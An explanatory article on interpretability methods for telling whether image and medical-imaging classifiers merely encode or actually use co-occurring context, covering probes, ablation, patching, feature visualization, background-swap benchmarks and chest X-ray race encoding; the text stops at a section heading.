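# How to tell whether an AI model uses a concept's surroundings or only encodes them

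## What it means for a model to encode a concept and to use it

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. An image classifier starts with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, and a training procedure changes them little by little until the network's answers match the labels that people gave to a collection of pictures. The procedure scores only the answers, not how the network arrives at them. Some things often appear together in photographs, such as phones and hands, boats and water, or horses and grass, so a network could get most phone pictures right by detecting hands. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a real example, image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

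*Co-occurring context* is anything that usually appears with the intended concept in the training data but isn't part of it. Context becomes a *shortcut* when a network relies on it because it predicted the right answer in training. A shortcut fails when the concept appears without that context, such as when a network that relies on hands to recognize phones sees a phone lying on a table.

Researchers often check whether a network takes such a shortcut by looking inside it for traces of the context, and they often find them. But a network can *encode* information, such as the presence of the hand, without *using* it later in its computation. Distinguishing encoding from use requires experiments that do more than look for traces.

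### Internal states, and how researchers read and change them

A network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result to the next. The list at a given layer, for a given input, is the network's *internal state* there. A list of, say, 768 numbers can be treated as a point in a 768-dimensional space. Researchers commonly assume that a concept corresponds to a *direction* in that space, and that the further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Some concepts, however, seem to fit curved surfaces better than lines.

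A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a concept from the network's internal state, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The most common kind, a linear probe, computes h·w + b, a weighted sum of the numbers in the state h plus a constant b, and predicts that the concept is present when the result is positive. Its weights w define a direction in the space of internal states.

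*Ablation* deletes or neutralises part of the state. To delete a probe's direction, researchers subtract the state's component along it, h′ = h − ((h·w)/‖w‖²)w, and run the remaining layers on the result. If performance drops more than it does after deleting a random direction, the deleted part mattered. The absence of such a drop is harder to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer by another route. Deleting one direction can also leave much of a concept behind, so more thorough methods, known as *concept erasure*, remove everything a linear probe could use.

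In *activation patching*, the researcher runs the network on a source input and a target input, copies part of the source's state into the target's run, and lets that run finish. If the answer shifts towards the source's answer, the copied part influences the decision, though patching can mislead when it creates a combination that no real input would produce. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction v to the network's state as it runs (h′ = h + αv). The direction is often the average state on inputs with the concept minus the average on inputs without it. Successful steering is evidence that the direction influences the output, but it does not explain the mechanism, and a direction that works on one set of inputs may fail on another.

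*Counterfactual data* are inputs in which one factor changes and the others stay fixed, such as a photograph of a phone in a hand and the same photograph with the hand painted out. Using them requires no access to the model's internals.

### Two definitions

Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, an audit of a test for inferring a drone's intentions from video, put the distinction formally. An internal state h encodes a concept C if the mutual information I(h; C) is greater than zero, or in practice greater than some small threshold. Mutual information measures how far knowledge of one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. A classifier f uses C if, for some pair of values,

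P(f(x) | do(C = c₁)) ≠ P(f(x) | do(C = c₂)).

The *do* comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. It means setting the concept to a value while leaving everything else unchanged. This differs from selecting inputs where the concept already has that value, because those inputs also tend to contain the context that co-occurs with the concept, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two.

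Su and Zhang add a property between these two, *decodability*, which is whether a given family of probes can recover the concept from the state. Suppose a quantity M is as often negative as positive, and the state contains only M². The state then carries information about the size of M, but no probe can recover its sign, and the guess for M with the smallest squared error is always zero. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that the state lacks information about the concept. A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the concept, either. Su and Zhang show this with a state that has two independent entries, M and Z, and a classifier that looks only at the sign of Z. A probe can read M perfectly even though the classifier's decision never depends on it.

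### The phone classifier

In real data the two entries are seldom independent, and that makes matters worse. Take an invented classifier that decides whether a picture contains a phone. Phones appear in half the pictures. A hand agrees with the phone in 95% of them: 95% of the pictures with a phone show a hand, and 95% of those without a phone show none. The internal state has two entries, p for the phone and q for the hand, each +1 when the thing is present and −1 when it is absent. The output is

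score = 3p + 0q,

and the classifier answers "phone" when the score is positive.

People often confuse three questions about the hand. The first is whether the hand in the picture changes the decision, which can be tested by editing the picture. The second is whether the hand can be read from the model's internal state, which requires a probe. The third is whether the part of the state that encodes the hand changes the decision, which requires ablating, patching or steering that part.

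The classifier here encodes the hand but does not use it. Painting the hand out of a phone picture changes q from +1 to −1 but leaves the score at 3. A probe with access to both entries detects hands with 100% accuracy by reading q. Overwriting q with any other number leaves every decision unchanged.

If we add a hand to every picture or remove it from every picture, the classifier answers "phone" half the time in both cases, because half the pictures contain a phone. Someone who only observed the classifier's answers could easily think it uses the hand, since it answers "phone" on 95% of the pictures that contain a hand and on 5% of those that do not. These rates differ because the pictures with hands are mostly the ones with phones.

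Now suppose the network had discarded the hand, so that its state held only p. A researcher trains a probe to detect hands, and the best available rule is "hand if p is +1". Of 1,000 pictures, 500 have a phone, and 475 of those also have a hand. Of the 500 without a phone, 475 have no hand. The probe is right 950 times, so it predicts hands with 95% accuracy from a state that contains only a phone signal. On balanced data, with 250 pictures for each combination of phone and hand, the same rule is right 500 times in 1,000, which is no better than chance.

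By the formal definition, the phone signal carries about 0.71 bits of information about the hand in the ordinary pictures and none in the balanced ones. Phones are informative about hands in the ordinary pictures, so the probe was not exactly wrong there. Encoding, defined as shared information, depends on the data as much as on the network.

The mistake becomes serious when the researcher ablates the direction the probe found. This sets p to zero, so the score is zero for every picture and the classifier can no longer tell phones from anything else. Although the ablation was sound, a researcher who trusts the probe's false label will conclude that the network depends on hands. Editing the picture would have exposed the mislabeling.

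The tests can also disagree in the other direction. If a network stores the hand in two places and can rely on either one, painting out the hand will change its decision, but deleting one copy from the state will not.

Something similar to the phone probe happens with real photographs. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes for 148 kinds of object on the internal states of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. For each object, they then collected pictures that the probe had wrongly labelled as containing it, and used these false alarms as the positive examples for a second probe. Although the second probe was trained without any pictures of the object, it detected the object in new pictures with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe and 50% for guessing. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity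 of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The directions for "sink" and "toilet", which are found in the same room, had a similarity of only 0.44. When the researchers generated images to match the ordinary car probe as closely as possible, the images contained roads and vegetation. False alarms can include look-alikes as well as familiar surroundings, so the 74% does not measure context alone, but it does show that fairly high accuracy guarantees little about what a probe detects.

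### Probes that learn too much

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. If it is flexible enough and has enough examples, it may memorise the answers, and its accuracy will then reflect the probe more than the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the same 45 tags as the real task and the same wherever the word occurred. These random tags have no basis in grammar, so a probe can only learn them word by word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this *control task*.

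The linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two were about equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the more flexible probe learned random tags almost as well. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's first two layers differently. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), while the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because each word's identity is easier to recover from the first.

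Control tasks suit properties of single words, but Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that it is less clear how to build one for properties of whole sentences. Selectivity can also conflict with other tests. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion.

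High selectivity does not rule out that a probe is detecting something that co-occurs with the concept. The phone-only probe will score about 50% on a control task that gives each picture a random label, because a rule based on one number with two values cannot memorise the labels. Its selectivity is an excellent 45 points, even though it is detecting phones rather than the concept.

### Readable but inert, influential but hard to read

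One reason a network encodes information it does not use is that it can pick up that information incidentally while learning a task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language models on tasks where a property, such as verb tense, was necessary for the answer and on tasks where it was not. Probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases.

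*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) traces the mismatch through the layers of a vision transformer. This kind of network cuts an image into square patches and keeps a separate internal state for each, plus one extra state, the CLS token, that gathers information about the whole image for the final answer. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer model to count between one and ten black squares and rectangles on a blank grid, and it reached 100% accuracy on both training and test images.

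For the transplants, they paired an image of two objects, A and B, with a copy from which they had removed B. In the early layers, copying the state of B's patch into the one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, as expected. In the middle layers, copying the state of A's patch also changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though A is in the same place in both images. The reverse transplant changed it from 2 to 1. Yet linear probes at those layers recovered the total count only poorly from the patches that held objects. In the final layers, the probes recovered the count from those patches with more than 90% accuracy, but transplanting the patches' states did not change the answer.

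By the middle layers, the count could be read from the CLS token with above 90% accuracy, but transplanting it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that in the middle layers the network is still moving information from the object patches into the CLS token, which overwrites a transplanted count. By the final layers, they suggest, the CLS token holds the settled answer and the patches no longer feed into it.

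A state that is "influential but hard to read" still encodes something about the count. Object A looks the same in both images, so transplanting its state could flip the answer only if the state differed between them, and that difference is information about the count. The information was probably rough, since the probe had to identify the exact count out of ten, while the transplant only had to change which of two answers the network gave. This fits a test with four objects, in which transplanting one object's state into an image of that object alone raised the answer from 1 to 2 and never to 4. The evidence comes from 20 image pairs and a single trained network.

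Similar gaps appear in language models. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 conversations between characters at four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, who never stated their credentials. A probe identified the partner's level most accurately at layer 8 of 80, with an accuracy of 0.79 (chance is 0.25). Injecting a difference in expertise at that layer had an effect of 0.01 on a scale where 1 is complete transfer, compared with 0.86 at layer 36. Some of that rise may be due to distance alone, because another probe measured the effect at the last layer, and a later injection passes through fewer layers before then. The effect on the model's output is better evidence. Late injections replaced about one in three of the five most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), while injections at layer 8 replaced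 almost none.

A model can use a concept indirectly even when ablating it has no effect. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read nesting depth from the state with a correlation of 0.67, but deleting that direction did not reduce accuracy. Blocking only the link through which a closing bracket gets information from its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by 1.4. Further interventions showed that the directions for depth and distance help determine where that link should point. The deletion result therefore shows only that the network could do without these directions in the place where the researchers deleted them, not that it made no use of them.

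### What counts as a representation

Papers often report that a network "represents" a concept, which can mean that the network encodes it, uses it or something in between. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts the existing notions of representation into three levels. At the most permissive level, any state that carries information about a thing represents it. A stricter notion requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format that the rest of the system could use; successful linear probes are usually evidence of this kind. The strictest requires that the information have a causal role in behaviour. The review does not rank the levels, since each suits different research, but the question of shortcuts requires the strictest.

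The permissive notion also makes it hard to determine what a state is about. The phone signal carries information about phones, hands, and anything else that tends to accompany phones, so on that notion it represents all of them. If the signal occurs when a phone is lying on a table with no hand nearby, we can't tell whether it correctly represents a phone or misrepresents a hand.

Some philosophers think the definition of representation should include the possibility of error. Harding proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information for its task, and if the pattern can misrepresent. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts the same three conditions for neural networks. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close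 to the first two but rejects the third, arguing that misrepresentation does not by itself explain why a system fails and so does not belong in a test for representation. Both sides still require that the system use the information. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise stresses the "consumers" of a state, the later processes that act on its content. It defends the looser engineering sense of "representation" as useful in practice, but holds that a serious theory must explain how a state that correlates with many things comes to be about one in particular.

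Showing that a model uses a concept does not establish how it uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance, meaning that changing a part changes behaviour, from causal role, meaning what the part does. In its example from neuroscience, a zebra finch's singing breaks down at once when experimenters suddenly silence a certain song region in its brain, but if they destroy the region permanently, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs circuits downstream, so the breakdown is poor evidence of what the region itself contributes. Similarly, when researchers delete one component of a neural network, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input.

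## Dumbbells with arms: image classifiers and the surroundings of an object

*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog, gave an early sign that image classifiers learn an object's surroundings along with the object. The researchers started with random noise and altered it step by step until a classifier gave it a high score for a chosen class. The pictures for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network's training images might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

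### Making an image that excites a class

The method, *feature visualization*, turns training around: it adjusts an image and leaves the network's weights alone. Let z(x) be the score for "dumbbell" that the network gives to image x. For every pixel, a computer works out how fast z would rise if that pixel became brighter. These rates together form the gradient ∇z(x), and the image takes a small step in that direction:

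x′ = x + η∇z(x),

where η sets the size of the step. Many repetitions turn the noise into an image with a very high score.

That image usually looks like noise, full of fine patterns that activate the network but mean nothing to a person. To get recognizable pictures, researchers instead maximize z(x) − λR(x), where R(x) is a penalty for unnatural-looking images and λ is the weight of that penalty. In 2015, Mordvintsev and colleagues required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. A stronger constraint, such as a second network that has learned what photographs look like, makes the pictures more realistic, but *Feature Visualization* (2017), a guide to the method, warns that it may then be unclear which parts came from the classifier and which from the constraint. If the second network's training photographs came from gyms, for example, it could easily add an arm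 to a dumbbell. The correlation constraint contained no information about arms, so the arms must have come from the classifier.

The picture therefore shows that arm-like pixels raise the dumbbell score, which is causal evidence that a probe cannot give. It doesn't show how much they raise it. If a dumbbell adds 10 points to the score and an arm adds 0.1, the procedure will draw both, as long as they don't need the same pixels, and the picture may look the same as if the arm added 5.

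The picture is also an extreme case, and it may show only one of several things that raise the class's score. The 2017 guide describes a unit in a network whose optimized image seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. When the procedure had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to fur. The optimized image doesn't show whether the classifier would miss a dumbbell lying on the floor, which has to be tested with photographs.

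### Faces and the tench

A similar question arises about the tench, a freshwater fish that anglers like to hold up for the camera. It is one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs for training classifiers. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (2021) describes a system in which a user defines a concept by labelling image patches, and a probe then learns to detect it. The human face was surprisingly important for the class "tench".

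That judgment came from a TCAV score. TCAV starts from the model's internal state for each tench picture and reports the share of pictures for which a tiny step in the concept's direction would raise the "tench" score. Like the dumbbell image, this share shows whether the face tends to raise or lower the "tench" score, but not by how much. A share of 90% could mean a large or a negligible effect in nine out of ten pictures.

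The tench also shows how much the search method affects which misleading features are found. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023) includes it in a dataset of 100 classes with misleading features and lists it among the 46 of those classes for which an earlier study had reported none.

A plausible list of concepts also may not account for the classifier's answers. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja tested seven methods that extract concepts automatically. For each class, they combined five concepts in a weighted sum and compared the resulting probabilities with the network's. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, the best method scored 0.195 and the worst 0.932. They also criticize the usual test of a concept's importance, which is to paint it grey or set it to zero. This may not remove the concept completely, and it can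 produce inputs so unlike real ones that the network's response means little. Editing photographs raises the same difficulty.

### Four versions of one photograph

The direct way to test whether a hand matters to a phone classifier is to change the hand and see whether the score changes. The hand and the phone can each be present or absent, so a complete test needs four versions of each picture. Here are invented scores for two classifiers. In the *additive* one, the hand is an independent cue, and in the *conditional* one, it matters only beside a phone.

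| Picture | Additive classifier | Conditional classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Phone and hand | 8 | 8 |
| Phone alone | 5 | 5 |
| Hand alone | 3 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The obvious edit, painting the hand out of a phone picture, lowers the score from 8 to 5 in both cases and so can't tell the two classifiers apart. The pictures without a phone can. The *main effect* of the hand is the average change it makes, with and without the phone:

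½[(both − phone alone) + (hand alone − neither)].

For the additive classifier this is ½(3 + 3) = 3, and for the conditional one ½(3 + 0) = 1.5. The main effect of the phone, worked out the same way, is ½(5 + 5) = 5 for the additive classifier and ½(8 + 5) = 6.5 for the conditional one. The *interaction* measures how far the hand's effect depends on the phone:

(both − phone alone) − (hand alone − neither).

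It is 3 − 3 = 0 for the additive classifier and 3 − 0 = 3 for the conditional one.

Whether the hand changes a classifier's decision depends on the threshold. If the classifiers answer "phone" above a score of 2, only the additive one mistakes an empty hand for a phone. If the threshold is 6, both miss a phone lying on a table. At 4, the hand changes no decision in these four pictures, but it could still raise a blurry phone that scores 3 on its own above the threshold.

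The interaction also depends on whether it is measured in scores or probabilities. Suppose the classifiers convert a score s into the probability 1/(1 + e^−s). In the additive classifier, the hand then raises the probability of a phone from 99.3% to 99.97% when there is a phone, and from 50% to 95.3% when there is none. The hand raises the score by the same amount in both cases, so a researcher has to say which scale they are using when they report an interaction.

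*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) applied part of this design to a model that detects tennis rackets in COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The model's accuracy on rackets was 86.6% in images with people and 41.2% in images without them. That difference alone is weak evidence, since rackets that nobody is holding may also be smaller or partly hidden. Removing the people from images that had both a racket and a person changed the model's prediction 63% of the time, which is stronger evidence. All of the model's false alarms were on images with people. This looks more like the additive pattern than the conditional one, though people without rackets may be near other things that resemble rackets.

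The edit has a weakness, because covering a person with a grey box also adds a box to the image. When the researchers retrained the model on edited images, they had to balance the edits so that the model didn't learn to use grey boxes as a new shortcut.

### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

The best-known test of this kind replaces the whole background. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built ImageNet-9 by sorting ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, fish and vehicle, with 450 test images in each. They used a program called GrabCut to trace the outline of each object. To remove an object from its background, they tiled the largest strip of the picture outside the object's bounding box over the box. They avoided neural networks that fill in missing areas, because such a network may have learned to fill in the missing part of a flower with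 an insect.

Models trained only on backgrounds reached 40 to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing, so the background of a photograph contains quite a lot of information about the object in it. But this doesn't show that a classifier uses the background when the object is also visible.

To test that, the researchers pasted the objects onto new backgrounds. In the *Mixed-Same* set, the new background comes from another picture of the same class, so a fish gets another fish's surroundings. In *Mixed-Rand*, it comes from a picture of a random class. The *background gap* is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

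The gap compares Mixed-Rand with Mixed-Same rather than with the original photographs because pasting itself lowers accuracy. ResNet50 got 96.2% of the originals right but only 82.3% of the Mixed-Same images, where the background still suited the class. Rough edges and leftover traces of the old background may explain much of that 13.9-point loss. Accuracy fell further, to 76.3%, on the random backgrounds of Mixed-Rand, so the gap is 6.0 points.

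The gaps ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 points for the five models trained on ImageNet, and from 12.6 to 22.0 points for models trained on just the nine classes. ResNet50's gap was 6.0 points when trained on ImageNet and 14.3 when trained on the nine classes, and Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. Training on finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more pictures of the same classes hardly changed it.

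An average gap also understates the effect of the worst backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier predict the background's class instead of the object's.

### Measurements on newer models

*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) reports background gaps for more recent networks, including DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) covers three ways of training an image network on pictures with captions: InfoNCE (the method behind CLIP), a variant called SigLIP, and LeVLJEPA itself.

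| Model | Training | Gap (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | ImageNet | 13.6 | Xiao and colleagues |
| EfficientNet-b0 | ImageNet | 11.9 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Wide-ResNet-50x2 | ImageNet | 8.7 | Xiao and colleagues |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 6.0 | Xiao and colleagues |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet, newer methods | 4.7 | Aniraj and colleagues |
| ViT-B | ImageNet, newer methods | 4.6 | Aniraj and colleagues |
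| DINOv2 ViT-B | Images without labels first | 6.0 | Aniraj and colleagues |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | Images without labels first | 5.3 | Aniraj and colleagues |
| InfoNCE | Captions, then nine classes | 12.1 | *LeVLJEPA* |
| SigLIP | Captions, then nine classes | 11.1 | *LeVLJEPA* |
| LeVLJEPA | Captions, then nine classes | 11.3 | *LeVLJEPA* |

Among models trained on ImageNet, the gap has shrunk but not closed, and DINOv2's more elaborate pre-training didn't help. For the last three rows, the researchers froze the network and trained a linear classifier on the nine classes of ImageNet-9. Training on nine classes was also associated with much larger gaps in 2020, so the larger gaps in these rows don't show that captions make a network more dependent on backgrounds.

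The last three rows also show why the choice of baseline matters. *LeVLJEPA* concludes that its own method is the least sensitive to backgrounds because its accuracy drops by 17.2 points from the original photographs to random backgrounds, compared with 18.1 for SigLIP. But SigLIP loses 7.0 of those points on same-class backgrounds, and LeVLJEPA loses only 6.0. The remaining loss, the background gap, is slightly larger for LeVLJEPA. Its apparent advantage is as likely to come from tolerating pasting better as from being less sensitive to backgrounds.

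Same-class and random backgrounds are only two points on a scale of how related a background is to the object. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models on objects placed against increasingly unrelated backgrounds. They gave each background the class of the photograph it came from, then compared that class with the object's class using the weights in a classifier's last layer, which are similar for similar classes. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points from the most related backgrounds to the least related, and every model, including CLIP, followed this trend. The trend partly depends on using classifier weights to measure similarity, since distances based on a dictionary-like hierarchy of word meanings gave a different curve. On a minority of backgrounds, however, often scenes with human surroundings, accuracy rose as the object became less related.

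Bersch and colleagues also tested backgrounds with the object painted out. Six representative models still picked the missing object's exact class from 1,000 options 13.3% of the time on average. About a quarter of their wrong predictions were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one.

### Separating the background from the paste

Pasting artefacts are a problem for all these experiments, and Mixed-Same only partly controls for them. A fish with a rim of blue water around it blends into another fish's background better than into a lawn, so a random background may make the seam more visible as well as changing the context. Bersch and colleagues checked for this by measuring how abruptly the picture changed at the object's edge in a separate sample of 30,000 images. After they adjusted for this abruptness, accuracy still fell with remoteness in all 35 models.

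*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) uses a more direct control. Li cut objects of eight kinds out of COCO photographs, pasted each one back onto its own photograph, and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers on 800 such images changed by more than eight. On one set of photographs, six of the 20 classifiers failed this check, so pasting alone can alter results. The check is imperfect because gains and losses can cancel out, and an object's edges match its own surroundings better than they match new ones.

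Li's main comparison avoids the second problem by using the same kinds of objects and backgrounds throughout. Each of the eight kinds of object is matched with one of eight kinds of background, and only the matching changes. The hard matching was chosen because twenty other classifiers did worst on it. On new photographs, the 14 classifiers that passed the check scored 50.3% on average with random matchings and 43.7% with the hard one. Blurring or trimming the edges of the objects made little difference to this drop.

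Most of the drop came from a few combinations, above all airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. The sea appears in only 2% of COCO's truck pictures, but a building appears in 37% of its airplane pictures. These classifiers weren't trained on COCO, so the airplane figure doesn't rule out a learned association, but a background can also be hard for reasons other than rarity. A façade full of windows and straight edges, for example, might make an airplane hard to pick out.

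Familiar backgrounds didn't help much either. Accuracy on airplanes was 51 points lower against buildings than against plain grey, but it was also about 4 points lower against clouds and 6 points lower against sky. None of the 64 combinations of object and background clearly raised accuracy by more than a point. The classifiers had only eight answers to choose from, so context could help less than it could in a choice among 1,000. Bersch and colleagues, who used all 1,000, found that accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower for objects on plain backgrounds than for the original photographs, though cutting and pasting may again explain some of that loss.

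### When context is good evidence

One objection is that a classifier should use context. Xiao and colleagues make this point too, noting that people also rely on surroundings, especially when an object is blurry or distorted. In their experiments, a model trained on random backgrounds became much more robust to background changes but lost accuracy on ordinary photographs. When test pictures resemble training pictures, the background contains useful information that a model loses by ignoring it.

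The two-by-two design helps make the disagreement more precise. The conditional classifier uses the hand to become more confident about a phone that is in the picture, which seems reasonable because a dark rectangle could also be a wallet. The additive classifier treats a hand as partial evidence of a phone even when the picture has none. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) investigates this error in vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. It attributes some of their mistakes about objects to learned co-occurrence, and tests this with images in which an inpainting model has altered the usual combinations. But with a high threshold, the conditional classifier will miss phones on tables, so it can be a poor choice for finding lost phones even if its use of hands is reasonable.

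Aniraj and colleagues' system first uses the whole picture to locate the object, where context helps, and then classifies the object using only the patches it has selected. This reduces the background gap to 2.4 points. The second stage has no access to the rest of the picture, so the remaining gap presumably comes from the selection, which may include some background or cut off part of the object.

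### Looking for the background inside the network

Edited photographs show whether the background matters, but not where in the network it takes effect. To find where, Bersch and colleagues applied a vision transformer's final classification step to the state of each image patch separately. In some of the pictures that the network got wrong, this step classified many patches as the correct object but not the CLS token, which determines the final answer, so the network had encoded the object without using it. A simple rule that took the patches into account corrected some of these errors and raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images used to develop it. In most of the additional errors, however, few patches were classified as the correct object, so most of the lost accuracy had a different cause.

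A patch's position does not reliably show where its information came from, because the layers of a transformer pass information between patches. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) found that two vision transformers predicted the object's class from background regions in about 90% of ordinary photographs. Covering the object made this figure drop steeply, so much of the apparent background evidence had come from the object.

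The same mixing can make activation patching miss a cue that the network uses. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran classifiers on pairs of images with and without a cue, such as the water behind a bird. At each layer, they patched the cue's location with its states from the run without the cue, and calculated how much of the cue's effect this undid:

W = (score with cue − score after patching) / (score with cue − score without cue).

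The phone picture scores 8 with a hand and 5 without. If patching the hand's location at an early layer lowers the score to 5.3, W = 2.7/3 = 0.9, so patching has removed nearly all of the hand's effect. If patching the same location at a late layer lowers the score only to 7.7, W is 0.1. Wang and Lu found this kind of decline across several datasets and networks. The cue's trace first spread to other locations while patching the original location still worked, but in later layers patching the original location stopped working. Someone who patched only a late layer could wrongly conclude that the network ignores the hand.

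Directions for concepts also have a background problem. In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on seven networks to mark which parts of an image belong to a concept, using more than 50 concepts such as "cat" and "boat". They then pasted the objects onto ten kinds of background and measured how well the marked area overlapped with the concept's true area. If a direction captured only the object, changing the background should make little difference to the overlap.

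For cats, the overlap was 8.4% better indoors than on an average background, while for horses and cows it was 12.5% and 19.1% worse. Such differences don't always mean that the direction has absorbed the concept's usual surroundings. The overlap for boats was 14.0% better than average on water, but it was also 18.0% better on fields. Open, uncluttered scenes made most objects easier to mark, and machinery made nearly all of them harder. The cat result is more convincing because indoor scenes were generally difficult.

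This kind of bias can come from the pictures used to define the concept or from the network itself. To separate the two, Schwalbe and colleagues retrained the probes on objects with random backgrounds. Any bias that this removes must have come from the original pictures, while the rest may come from the network. The new directions differed considerably from the old ones and worked better on unusual backgrounds, so at least part of the bias came from the original pictures. Without this check, deleting a "cat" direction may also delete some information about living rooms.

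## Chest X-rays: disease classifiers that encode a patient's race and sex

A chest X-ray classifier estimates which diseases an image shows. If a disease is more common in one group of patients in the training data, the classifier could use group membership as a shortcut, much as a phone classifier could use hands. Testing whether a classifier uses race is harder than testing whether it uses hands, because nobody knows which features of an X-ray reveal race, so nobody can paint them out.

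Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict from medical images whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White, a task radiologists generally regard as impossible. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On chest X-rays, the AUC was 0.97 to 0.99 for new patients from the same source and 0.91 to 0.98 for patients from other hospitals.

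The researchers looked for a simple explanation of how the networks predict race and didn't find one. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, disease labels with at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together with 0.65. Networks still predicted race well after the researchers clipped the brightest pixels to hide bone density, and after they filtered images so heavily that radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays. The networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole. Differences in how hospitals take the images may still contribute. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that the view (the patient's position relative to the X-ray beam) is a major contributor.

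These networks learned to recognize race because race was the label in their training data. Their success shows that X-rays contain the information, but a classifier trained on diseases may or may not use it. Gichoya and colleagues nevertheless wrote that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups. They based this on earlier reports that disease classifiers make more errors on some groups, and acknowledged that their own study had found no new disparities. Models could be able to recognize race and also make more errors on some groups without the first causing the second.

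### Reusing a disease classifier's layers

A more direct test starts from a disease classifier. Researchers freeze all its layers except the last, then train a new last layer to predict race. This amounts to a linear probe on the final internal state. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, ran this test with controls that show how little a positive result means. These are their AUCs on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays:

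| What the frozen layers had learned from | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Diseases, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Race was as predictable from the ImageNet network's state as from the disease classifier's, even though the ImageNet network had never processed an X-ray. Sex was predictable from either network's state with an AUC above 0.90. All these states encode race and sex, but there is no sign in this comparison that learning about diseases added to the encoding. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports AUCs of 0.93 for sex and 0.77 for race from another disease classifier, similar to those from the ImageNet network here.

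Glocker and colleagues also point out that two tasks can rely on the same features without being related. Suppose a state has two independent entries, a and b, with equal variance. If the diagnosis depends on a + b and race on a − b, both use the same two numbers, but a + b and a − b are uncorrelated. A new last layer could easily predict race from the state, even though the diagnosis score doesn't rise or fall with race.

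### Error rates and the make-up of the test set

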